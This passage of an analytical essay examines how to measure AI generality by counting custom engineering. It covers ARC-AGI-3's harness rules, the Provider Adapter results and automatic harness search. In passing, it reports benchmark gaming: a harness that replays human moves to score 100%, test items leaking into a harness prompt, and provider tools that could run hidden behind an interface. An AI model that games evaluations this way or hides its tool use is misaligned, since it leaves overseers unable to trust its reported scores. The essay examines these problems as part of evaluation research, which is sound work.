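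The count of human training hours should include the trainers' time but not the trainee's own practice, since custom engineering is work that others do to prepare the system. Including trainers' time makes a large difference in skilled professions. For example, a system that needs 500 hours of engineering to read scans as well as a median radiologist is far from working without customization, but senior doctors may well spend more than 500 hours supervising one trainee.

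The alternative is to test skills that schooling barely affects. ARC-AGI-3's designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. Experience probably still helps, because anyone who has played puzzle games expects the arrow keys to move something and later levels to combine earlier tricks. ARC Prize neither selected nor excluded people for puzzle experience.

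*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* keeps schooling in the human baseline because it aims to predict how systems will do in real situations, which require knowledge that people usually get from formal education. This makes sense for predicting usefulness at work, but less sense for comparing how efficiently people and machines learn.

### Are people general?

Using people as the baseline also suggests that human ability is a good example of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call this generality an illusion. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and planning, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots.

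Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that play far better than he does can run on ordinary computers and are not especially hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. It is circular to define generality by what people can do and then hold people up as the model of it.

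Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the argument rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

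That answer is right about universality, but it applies equally to a person and a pocket calculator, since every physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Systems can still differ in how general they are. Carlsen could learn bookkeeping, but a chess program can't, however well it plays. Chollet's objection that a program's skill may be its builders' work also applies to the chess example.

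The argument does give good reason not to treat the human level as a natural ceiling. Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, with the aim of exceeding people at anything important. An effort curve can accommodate this aim because the target for each task must be fixed but need not be human. The firm could require 99.9% of invoices to be correct, which no clerk achieves, and count the hours needed to reach that level.

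Human baselines are still convenient because they show that a task is possible and prevent testers from setting the bar at whatever level their own system reaches. But they are little help for tasks that people do very badly, such as finding a moth in the dark by echolocation, for which a bat would be a better baseline.

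## ARC-AGI-3: a benchmark that limits custom set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure what a system can do with almost no custom engineering. It consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses a key, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

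Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which run on their makers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. It keeps the other 55 fully private for its annual competition. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the human baseline, and a system that finishes every level about as efficiently as the baseline scores 100%.

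### One short prompt for every model

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, it barred harnesses from official scoring. Some software still had to pass each grid to the model and carry out its move, but it was the same for every model and did little else. The models received no tools, and all got the same five-sentence prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three sentences explain that the model must state its action, that the last action in its reply counts, and that the whole reply stays visible on the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes.

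*ARC-AGI-3* justifies the rule by describing two kinds of overfitting. One, task-specific overfitting, is preparation for particular games the developer has seen. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. For this reason, ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for this type of game in general. A developer might train a model on thousands of artificial games like these, or write advice into the harness that works for most ARC-AGI-3 games. Keeping games private doesn't prevent this, because advice such as "try every key once, then look for whatever moved" helps as much on an unseen game as on a public one.

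The winning entry in a summer 2025 preview competition, from Tufa Labs, was an image-processing network that learned by trial and error which actions change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, while the best general-purpose model at ARC-AGI-3's launch scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the games differed, but the network is clearly less general than the model despite its higher score.

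ARC Prize wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who prepare it. *ARC-AGI-3* says that a future AGI should cope with unfamiliar tasks without people preparing it for each one. This is a good argument for excluding task-specific harnesses, but the March rule also excluded general-purpose harnesses, including those that a model's maker uses in all its own products. Most of the later disagreement about the scores comes from this broader exclusion.

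### The Duke test

ARC Prize also had some experimental evidence for the rule. Before the launch, it sponsored a research team at Duke University whose harness lets a model write and run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. The researchers developed the harness on three public games and solved all three in about as many actions as people take. ARC Prize then ran it on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen, and reported the results for two games.

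Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it on a variant of the game tr87, but 0% both times on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that neither the models' visual perception nor the format of the test was limiting their performance. It also concluded that engineered harnesses are not useful for measuring progress towards AGI, because their performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, let alone to other domains.

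The first conclusion holds for tr87, because one success is enough to prove it. Opus 4.6 can read that game's grids and reply in the required format well enough to play about as efficiently as people do, so something else caused its 0% score. It is still unclear whether the conclusion holds for bp35.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. By ARC Prize's own account, the researchers had seen neither tr87 nor bp35 when they built the harness. The harness transferred to one and failed on the other, and two games are too few to show which result is typical.

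An average over all 25 public games would be much more informative, and there is something close to one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outside developers post their own results, lists a coding agent by the same Duke researchers at 50.2% on the public set. Suppose it scored a perfect 100% on the three games that the team first worked on. The other 22 must then have averaged about 43%:

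(25 × 50.2 − 3 × 100) ÷ 22 ≈ 43

The listing doesn't name the model, and the team may have improved the agent after seeing more games, so this doesn't exactly repeat ARC Prize's test. Still, a harness that worked only on familiar games would score about 12% (3 ÷ 25).

Results on these two games don't show whether the Duke harness would help in other domains. To find out, somebody would have to run it on tasks such as invoice entry or drawing up a hospital rota and compare the results with those of the model alone.

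### From under 1% to 100%

The four frontier models that ARC Prize tested at launch all scored under 1%: Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The next releases, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores rose quickly after that.

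| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official (one short prompt) | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with two extra settings | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
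| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 79% |

The Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the 79% from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a slightly higher score for Fable 5.2, 81.2%, in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. In the same results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the Standard harness and 97.5% with a Provider Adapter.

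Many press reports compare scores in this table that were measured under different conditions. In July The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI measured Sol's score on the public games, while ARC Prize measured Opus 5's on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol's 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games, and Opus 5 would be ahead. This is a rough guess, since the ratio comes from a single model.

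The same thing happened in September, when OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% and many outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump in under two months.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set of games is harder. In March it called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones, but in its *Official Testing Policy* it now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects systems to score lower on them. Sol's two official scores fit the March description. Until ARC Prize reconciles the two statements, a score on one set can't be confidently converted into a score on the other.

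Besides the April change to the scoring rule, ARC Prize made a small change to the official conditions around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, rewording its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. The new wording can't explain much of the rise in scores, because Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% and nearly all of the gains came later.

The budget for each run changed more. The testing policy caps a single run at $10,000, and after Opus 4.8 exceeded the cap, ARC Prize announced a hard limit on spending per game. Yet its GPT-6 Astra runs cost $17,000 to $50,000 each. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses. A weaker model might have scored somewhat higher than its official figure with the same budget.

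A bigger uncertainty is what the models practised on before the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic did not explain the gain and calls targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. ARC Prize can't check whether models were trained on look-alike games. One of its defences is to test commercial services only if they bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a company to build models that do well at many things. This rule lowers the risk, but such a company can still assign a small team to build puzzle games for training.

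### What the Provider Adapter does

The two extra settings that OpenAI used in July became the basis of the Provider Adapter harness, and both concern memory. OpenAI looked into them because it could not understand why Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game, did so badly on small puzzles. OpenAI describes the official harness of the time roughly as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid as text, together with a record of past moves and the short notes that the model left beside them.
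2. The model reasons privately, often at length, and then replies with an action and perhaps another note.
3. The harness keeps the reply and discards the private reasoning. On the next turn the model has to interpret the game again, without the thoughts that led to its last move.
4. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 grids. Level 6 of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model might no longer be able to see the start of that level by the time it reaches the end.

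With the adapter, the provider keeps the private reasoning and returns it to the model on the next turn, so the model can continue a plan instead of reconstructing it. ARC Prize can't read this stored reasoning. When the conversation grows too long, the software condenses it into a summary, a step called compaction. For Sol, the two changes together roughly tripled the score on the public games and cut the text the model generated to a sixth.

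GPT-6 Astra gained at every level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. This makes little difference, since the gap at maximum effort is 36 points instead of 37. The adapter also saved money. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting, ARC Prize found that adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

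The 61-point gain in the bottom row of the table is odd. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the adapter has nothing to keep, so the gain would have to come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history. ARC Prize reports the two features only in combination, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributes.

### Is the adapter custom engineering?

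The adapter is a general-purpose harness. It doesn't meet the definition of custom engineering, because nobody built it for a particular kind of task. OpenAI built both features for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and any paying developer can switch them on. Neither contains anything about grids, keys or levels, and both would help just as much with a long bookkeeping job.

The adapter is also allowed under the distinction Chollet drew in July between custom-made harnesses and general settings. He conceded that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

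One reason for hesitation is that OpenAI chose these settings after studying Sol's failed attempts at this test. Choosing a configuration because it raises the score is a mild form of tuning, even if the configuration is general. The tuning here was very mild, because it involved only two settings and OpenAI already had both turned on in its own products. A company that tried four hundred general settings and kept the best would be much closer to custom engineering.

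Outsiders also can't read the stored reasoning. ARC Prize turns off tools such as code execution by default, but in March it acknowledged that a provider could run its own tools behind the interface without outsiders knowing. An adapter that passes unreadable data back and forth makes such hidden tool use a little harder to rule out.

The Standard harness isn't neutral either, because it removes the earlier reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to work with. This tests them under conditions that never occur in use. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and models the same way as far as possible, and the people in its study remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person tested under the Standard harness's conditions would forget every thought between moves and have only a notepad. The adapter's memory conditions are closer to those of the human testers.

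The adapter score is the relevant one for a firm estimating how much work a model will need, because a developer can turn on the two settings in a few minutes. As TNW points out, the settings are sold to the same customers through the same interface as the model. This weakens TNW's objection that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system rather than to the model on sale.

ARC Prize predicted this kind of migration at the launch, citing step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first added to GPT-3 through the prompt and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. If good general ideas keep moving from the harness into the model, a rule that bans harnesses will cover different things each year.

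### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Before GPT-6 Astra launched, several teams had reported scores near 100% with older models. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, compares that score, achieved with Claude Opus 5, with the model's official 30.16% and presents the gap as unused intelligence. But it mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, while ARC Prize measured 30.16% on the 55 semi-private games. The two scores therefore differ in both the harness and the games used.

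Strands Agents also describes its harness as the same minimal one that developers use in production. The toolkit is general, but the published code around it is less so. This code converts the game's grid to text, stores the latest board in a file, and prompts the model to write its next moves in ARC-AGI-3's own action format. It also borrows its method from PRO-LONG, a harness from one of ARC Prize's early testing partners. An engineer would have to replace those parts to use this set-up for invoices, so some of the work behind the 99.95% is custom engineering, though probably not much.

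Nvidia has a similar result. Its AVO harness scored 100% with Opus 5, according to Strands Agents, and TNW reports that it cleared every level. Neither source identifies the set of games, so the result could mean that Opus 5 can play unfamiliar games almost perfectly with the right software, or that it can play 25 games that anyone can study in advance.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a cleaner comparison because it has three results on the same public games. It scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.35% with the Schema harness, in which the model tests its program of each game's rules against what happens. The general settings therefore added 25 points and the research harness another 57. The second gain is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues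 reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

The community leaderboard also shows that tools alone don't produce such scores. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent, to play the games with memory and code execution, and the agent scored 5.2% on the public set. That was in May, so a weaker model may partly explain the low score. By July, three leaderboard entries had reached 99% or more. All three have the model check its theories of the rules against the game's history or plan with a program that simulates the game.

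ARC Prize can check such scores by rerunning an open-source entry on the semi-private games, and it accepts the new score if that is within 15 percentage points of the public one. It does this only for submissions it considers exceptional, and it has not rerun any of the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 entries on the community leaderboard.

### The argument over the ban

Critics call the ban on tools arbitrary. They argue that people who use AI for work almost always use it with tools, and companies now sell harnesses as products, so a test that excludes them measures something few customers will ever use. Some also argue that an overfitted harness would fail on hidden games, so one that succeeds there has passed the test that matters, and ARC Prize needs private games but no rule about software.

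The competition results ARC Prize released in December are good evidence for half of this argument. Tufa Labs, which had won the 2025 preview with 12.58%, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% on games that entrants never saw. The Austrian runner-up finished 1.4 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Harnesses built for these games can evidently carry over to new ones, contrary to what ARC Prize concluded from the Duke test.

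But the same result shows why hidden games are not enough. When ARC Prize (2026) awarded its mid-year prize, Tufa Labs' leading entry was a small open-source language model that played by writing and running code. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, with one short prompt and on a different set of hidden games. Their scores suggest the two are about equally good at ARC-AGI-3, but the Tufa Labs team had worked on this type of game since at least the summer of 2025, while GPT-6.2 Astra is a model that anybody can also ask to draft a contract. Hidden games can't detect this difference, because the Tufa Labs system generalises well within the one domain it was made for. Only a record of the preparation, or a test in another domain, would distinguish them.

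So the case for excluding task-specific harnesses from the official score holds up, but the case for excluding all harnesses was always weaker. ARC Prize came to nearly the same position in September, and now reports two results that it says answer separate questions. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface that favours no provider. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions.

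The answer to the second question may soon stop being informative. Three models have now scored 97.5% or more with an adapter, so the test no longer separates them when they use one. The gap between the two harnesses also no longer measures how much an adapter could help, because scores can't go above 100%. Scores on the Standard harness still have room to rise, and Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra there by about ten points.

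ARC Prize also says that full marks on either harness do not prove that a system is AGI, and it said so at the launch, well before any model came close. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike much real work. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after the Astra result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". A perfect score means that a system needed no custom engineering for 55 games of one type, but it is weak evidence of how much engineering the same system would need for a tenancy contract. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

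## Harnesses built by people and harnesses built by models

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness. The harness matters less for most ordinary work, such as repairing software, and least when the model can improvise whatever the harness leaves out. Models have also started writing harnesses themselves. This complicates a measure based on custom engineering, which counts only the work that people do, because a harness that no person wrote would seem to count as no engineering.

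### What a specialised harness adds

To measure what specialisation adds, researchers have to run the same model in both a specialised harness and a general one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, as part of a project with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Their general harness used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. The specialised harnesses came from earlier research, and each contained knowledge of one benchmark. For example, the specialised harness for CORE-Bench Hard, where the task is to reproduce the computations in a scientific paper, has prompts that direct the model through that task.

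The specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. If the two harnesses were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, the specialised one would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. Its advantage is therefore clear for software repair and less certain for reproducing papers. The general harness cost less to run in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

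Kapoor and colleagues also meant to compare harnesses on an airline customer-service test, but they dropped the specialised harness after discovering that the worked examples in its prompt included items from the test. They noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs. A published task-specific harness can evidently contain some of the answers as well as knowledge of the task.

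Specialised harnesses help some models more than others. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one specialised harness and OpenAI's models did better in another, so testing with only one would have favoured one company's models. This bias is hard to correct for afterwards. By October 2026 the leaderboard's data covered 54 models and 13 harnesses, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing, so their effects can be only partly separated.

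*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models in a specialised set-up for each domain and in one general set-up. Most lost 10% to 30% of their score in the general set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% on reasoning tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7% on average. These are 2025 models, but the differences between them show why ranking models by their specialised scores can mislead.

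### Coding with little more than a command line

General harnesses have caught up most in coding. In early 2025, tools made for repairing software still helped a lot. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 52.8% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a hundred-line harness whose only tool is a command line. A harness that added editing tools raised this to 63.2%, or 52 more repairs out of 500, and the model maker's own harness reached 63.7%. Among the later OpenAI models in the same survey, the best result was 82.6%, with mini-SWE-agent.

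In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare harnesses using a single later model, GPT-5.4, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

| Harness | Who built it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | People | 47.2% |
| Terminus-2 | People | 62.9% |
| One command-line tool and nothing else | People, with very little work | 69.7% |
| Codex | People | 71.9% |
| The command-line harness after ten rounds of automatic revision | GPT-5.4 | 77.0% |

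The bare harness beat two of the three harnesses that people had developed at length and trailed the third, Codex, by about two tasks. A command line is a very general tool, since a model that can program can use it to make whatever other tools it needs. In such cases, the model does the work that engineers once put into the harness, usually in scripts that it throws away afterwards.

Some harnesses still improve results by changing what a model attempts. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Claude Code had ten tries at choosing 10,000 training examples, and a language model labelled each try for originality and soundness. With only the task description, 27% of tries used a new kind of method and 47% were shallow adjustments, such as taking slightly more examples from one source. An optional list of approaches raised the share of new methods to 43%, but the agent mostly named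 more sophisticated methods and then went back to adjusting proportions.

When the researchers required the agent to turn a published method into code on every try, the share of new methods rose to 67% and the shallow adjustments disappeared. In the best session, the agent picked examples that were hard for the model being trained, then discarded the hardest as probable errors. That session's score of 34.9 beat two published methods that used ten times as many examples. But only 20% of tries under the requirement brought an immediate improvement, compared with 30% under the open prompt. The requirement made the agent persist with ideas that took several tries to work.

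Such an order takes little custom engineering. The instruction "choose a published method, adapt it and check the result" would apply equally well to planning a hospital rota, and only the summaries of data-selection papers were specific to the job. The same agent also did well without such help on another problem, filtering data to train a model that matches images to captions, where it scored 0.166 against 0.147 for the best published filter.

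### How a model builds a harness

In an automatic harness search, models take over the cycle that an engineer goes through with a failing agent. The version by Lin and colleagues uses GPT-5.4 in three roles:

1. A working agent attempts every task at least twice with the current harness, and each task's tests score the result.
2. A second agent reads the records of these attempts and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
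3. A third agent edits the harness. For each edit it notes the failure it is responding to, and it predicts which tasks the edit will fix and which it might break.
4. The working agent tries all the tasks again. A program compares the predictions with the new scores and undoes edits that did not work.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. In the first round, another agent gathered a few reusable procedures from public coding agents, so the start was not completely bare. The revised harness scored 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Barbaste and colleagues cite this result as 71.9%, but in Lin and colleagues' results that figure is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.

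To find out where the gain came from, Lin and colleagues added each revised part to the bare harness separately.

| Part added | What the model had written | Tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 12 lessons about easily missed cases | 75.3% | +5.6 points |
| Tools | A 1,364-line command-line tool that shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) | A final check before the agent may finish | 71.9% | +2.2 |
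| System prompt (standing instructions) | 79 lines of working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The gains from the three useful parts add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to recheck its work, so together they waste steps on long tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the memory alone scored 63.3%, against 53.3% for the full harness. Each task in the full benchmark is worth about one point, so the smaller changes may be noise. Still, 12 short lessons helped more than 1,364 lines of code, which is another reason not to measure engineering by length.

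The third agent was much better at predicting which tasks an edit would fix than which it would break. About 34% of the fixes it predicted happened, five times the rate of random guessing. Only 12% of the breakages it predicted happened, about twice the random rate, and it predicted 11% of the breakages that occurred. An engineer who could predict which working tasks an edit would break could still contribute to the search.

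### Better harnesses or more attempts

Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to revise the harness and to report its final score. With two attempts per task in each of ten rounds, the search included at least 1,780 scored attempts at those tasks. They also ran the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, where it beat the bare harness by 0.4 points, or two tasks in 500, and used 12% less text. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of models from three other companies by 5 to 10 points. This shows that the harness did not only help GPT-5.4, but those models were tested on the same tasks used to revise it.

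In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave every method a budget of five rounds on a repaired version of the benchmark, to distinguish the effect of a better harness from that of extra attempts. The scores below are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
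| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, then choose one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Search for one harness to use on all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Revise a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Plain retrying beat the search for a shared harness in both columns. The right-hand column overstates how well every method would do in practice, because the tests show which attempt succeeded, and a firm without those tests could not choose as well. Wang and colleagues then let the search use 45 tasks, chose the best harness on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. It solved 63.2% of them, the same as the starting harness.

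Wang and colleagues ran a harder test than Lin and colleagues, with half as many rounds and without the agent that borrowed procedures from elsewhere. They also suggest that a harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, since a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that a model can solve at all.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on unseen tasks when the starting harness lacked something important. Nine models took turns revising a harness for one fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could test their revisions on 160 tasks, and the final score came from 448 others.

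| Kind of task | Starting harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's harness | Specialised harnesses built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and hard questions | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General assistant tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 16.6 of the 17.8 points that the human-built harnesses added. About four-fifths of its gain came from the search tasks, where it wrote tools for searching the web and cleaning up the pages. The office tasks required particular working methods rather than an obvious missing tool, and the models gained little on them. Huang and colleagues ran each search only once. They also selected tasks whose scores depend heavily on harness quality, so gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller.

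The harness that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote was also less general than its overall score suggests. It was supposed to be a single harness for everything, but it sorted tasks by type and gave each type its own instructions, even distinguishing between the two office benchmarks. This makes it closer to several task-specific harnesses. The final test couldn't reveal this because its 448 unseen tasks came from the same benchmarks as the other 160.

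### When the harness does the answering

A strong model can also build a harness for a weak one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tried this on four tests of reasoning about what other people know, believe and want. In each of 72 runs, a builder model received instructions and 195 questions with answers. It wrote a harness, tested it on those questions, and could revise it any number of times before submitting it for a test on 3,900 questions.

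On its own, GPT-5.4 mini answered 48.8% of the questions correctly. It averaged 76.3% in the 57 harnesses that models wrote for it, and reached 91.2% in the best one, written by GPT-5.5. A harness designed by people for this kind of reasoning reached 93.9%. The models came close to that score after only two to 15 tests each on the 195 questions.

Much of the improvement came from answering questions with code instead of the small model. For example, builders noticed that many questions depend on whether a character saw something happen, and they wrote code to work out the answer from the text. In one run, code answered every question and scored 87.9%, so the harness would have scored the same with any other model or with none. Chollet's comparison to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof applies to such a program, though here another model wrote the program.

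The 91.2% therefore reflects GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and 195 answers together. The runs in which GPT-5.4 mini built its own harness are the relevant ones for measuring its generality. Without help from a stronger model, it reached 70.6% in one coding environment and 65.6% in another, gains of 22 and 17 points.

Harnesses can also hurt performance. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 76.1% to an average of 87.1% with harnesses, but every builder lowered its score on at least one of the four tests, usually one where it already did well.

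### Tools made during the task

The searches described so far all took place before the final test. Some agents instead build their harness while doing the task. One of them, Continual Harness, keeps notes, saves useful programs as "skills", and can create smaller agents for subtasks. Periodically, in a separate call, the model rereads what has happened and rewrites the notes, skills, smaller agents and the agent's own instructions without restarting the task.

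*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that its system began with no hand-made tools and reached early and middle milestones in Pokémon Red and Emerald about as efficiently as a hand-built harness. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the system scored 20.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and cost $774. Hermes, another general agent that can save skills, scored 8.3% with the same model and cost $5,674.

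Hermes completed 70 levels and Continual Harness 64, but Hermes used 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it completed, compared with 1.5 times for Continual Harness. The gap is partly due to the stopping rules. Continual Harness stopped a level after five times the human number of actions, so its average could never exceed five times the baseline, while Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions. Saved programs probably explain some of the rest, since they produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions, whereas Hermes kept rewriting similar programs and almost never saved one.

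Karten's team had also made three changes for ARC-AGI-3, including triggering a rewrite after each completed level. These changes are a small amount of custom engineering for this type of game, though the agent still had to discover every game's rules by itself.

Some people who wrote tools for these games got better results without them. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the Tufa Labs team found that its small model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. The third-placed entrant for the same mid-year prize built a system to generate several possible moves and choose between them, but scored best with it switched off. Neither account is a controlled experiment, but both are consistent with the strong results of bare command-line harnesses.

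GPT-6 Astra improvised on a larger scale in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run code while it plays. In one public game, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. Another program checked predictions against what happened. The patrol program would clearly count as task-specific engineering if an engineer had written it. ARC Prize cautions that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the people it tested could not run code.

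Wang and colleagues measured how much this kind of building raises scores on the same 25 public games. They gave each model 2,000 actions per game and started from a strong harness designed for visual puzzles. With the harness fixed, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3%. When it could write its own notes, it scored 59.3%, and when it could also write tools and skills, it scored 77.5%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2% under the same three conditions.

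The contrast with Terminal-Bench makes sense because a command line already suits most terminal tasks, but nobody can prepare the right tool for a game whose rules are unknown. A model therefore gains a lot if it can make one while playing.

### How to count work that a model did

When a model writes a tool from the task alone, the custom engineering is zero, and the measure rightly treats the system as more general. Engineers' work was counted so that human problem-solving wouldn't be credited to the machine, and GPT-6 Astra worked out how the patrols move without a human solving any of it.

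An automatic search is different because it needs scores, which somebody has to supply. Suppose three systems reach the median clerk's standard on invoices, each by a different route.

| | An engineer writes the prompt | A model searches with scores | A model works it out on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's work | 16 hours | 1 hour, to export old invoices | None |
| Scored attempts | 60 test runs | 4,000 (20 passes over 200 invoices) | None |
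| Where the scores come from | Samples the engineer collected | Entries that clerks made long ago | Not needed |

If we count only people's hours, the last two systems look almost equally general. They differ on antique jewellery, which has no ledger of correct valuations. If a dealer spends two hours valuing each of 200 pieces for the search to learn from, that adds 400 hours of custom engineering, while the system that works things out on the job still needs none.

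In the hospital rota example, time limits the search. If the only real test of a rota is to run the ward on it for a month, even 60 attempts would take five years. Someone could build a simulated hospital instead, but building it would also be engineering work. A search can therefore need almost no human work where scores are plentiful, as in programming, and a prohibitive amount elsewhere. Testing a measure only on tasks that are easy to score would not reveal this difference.

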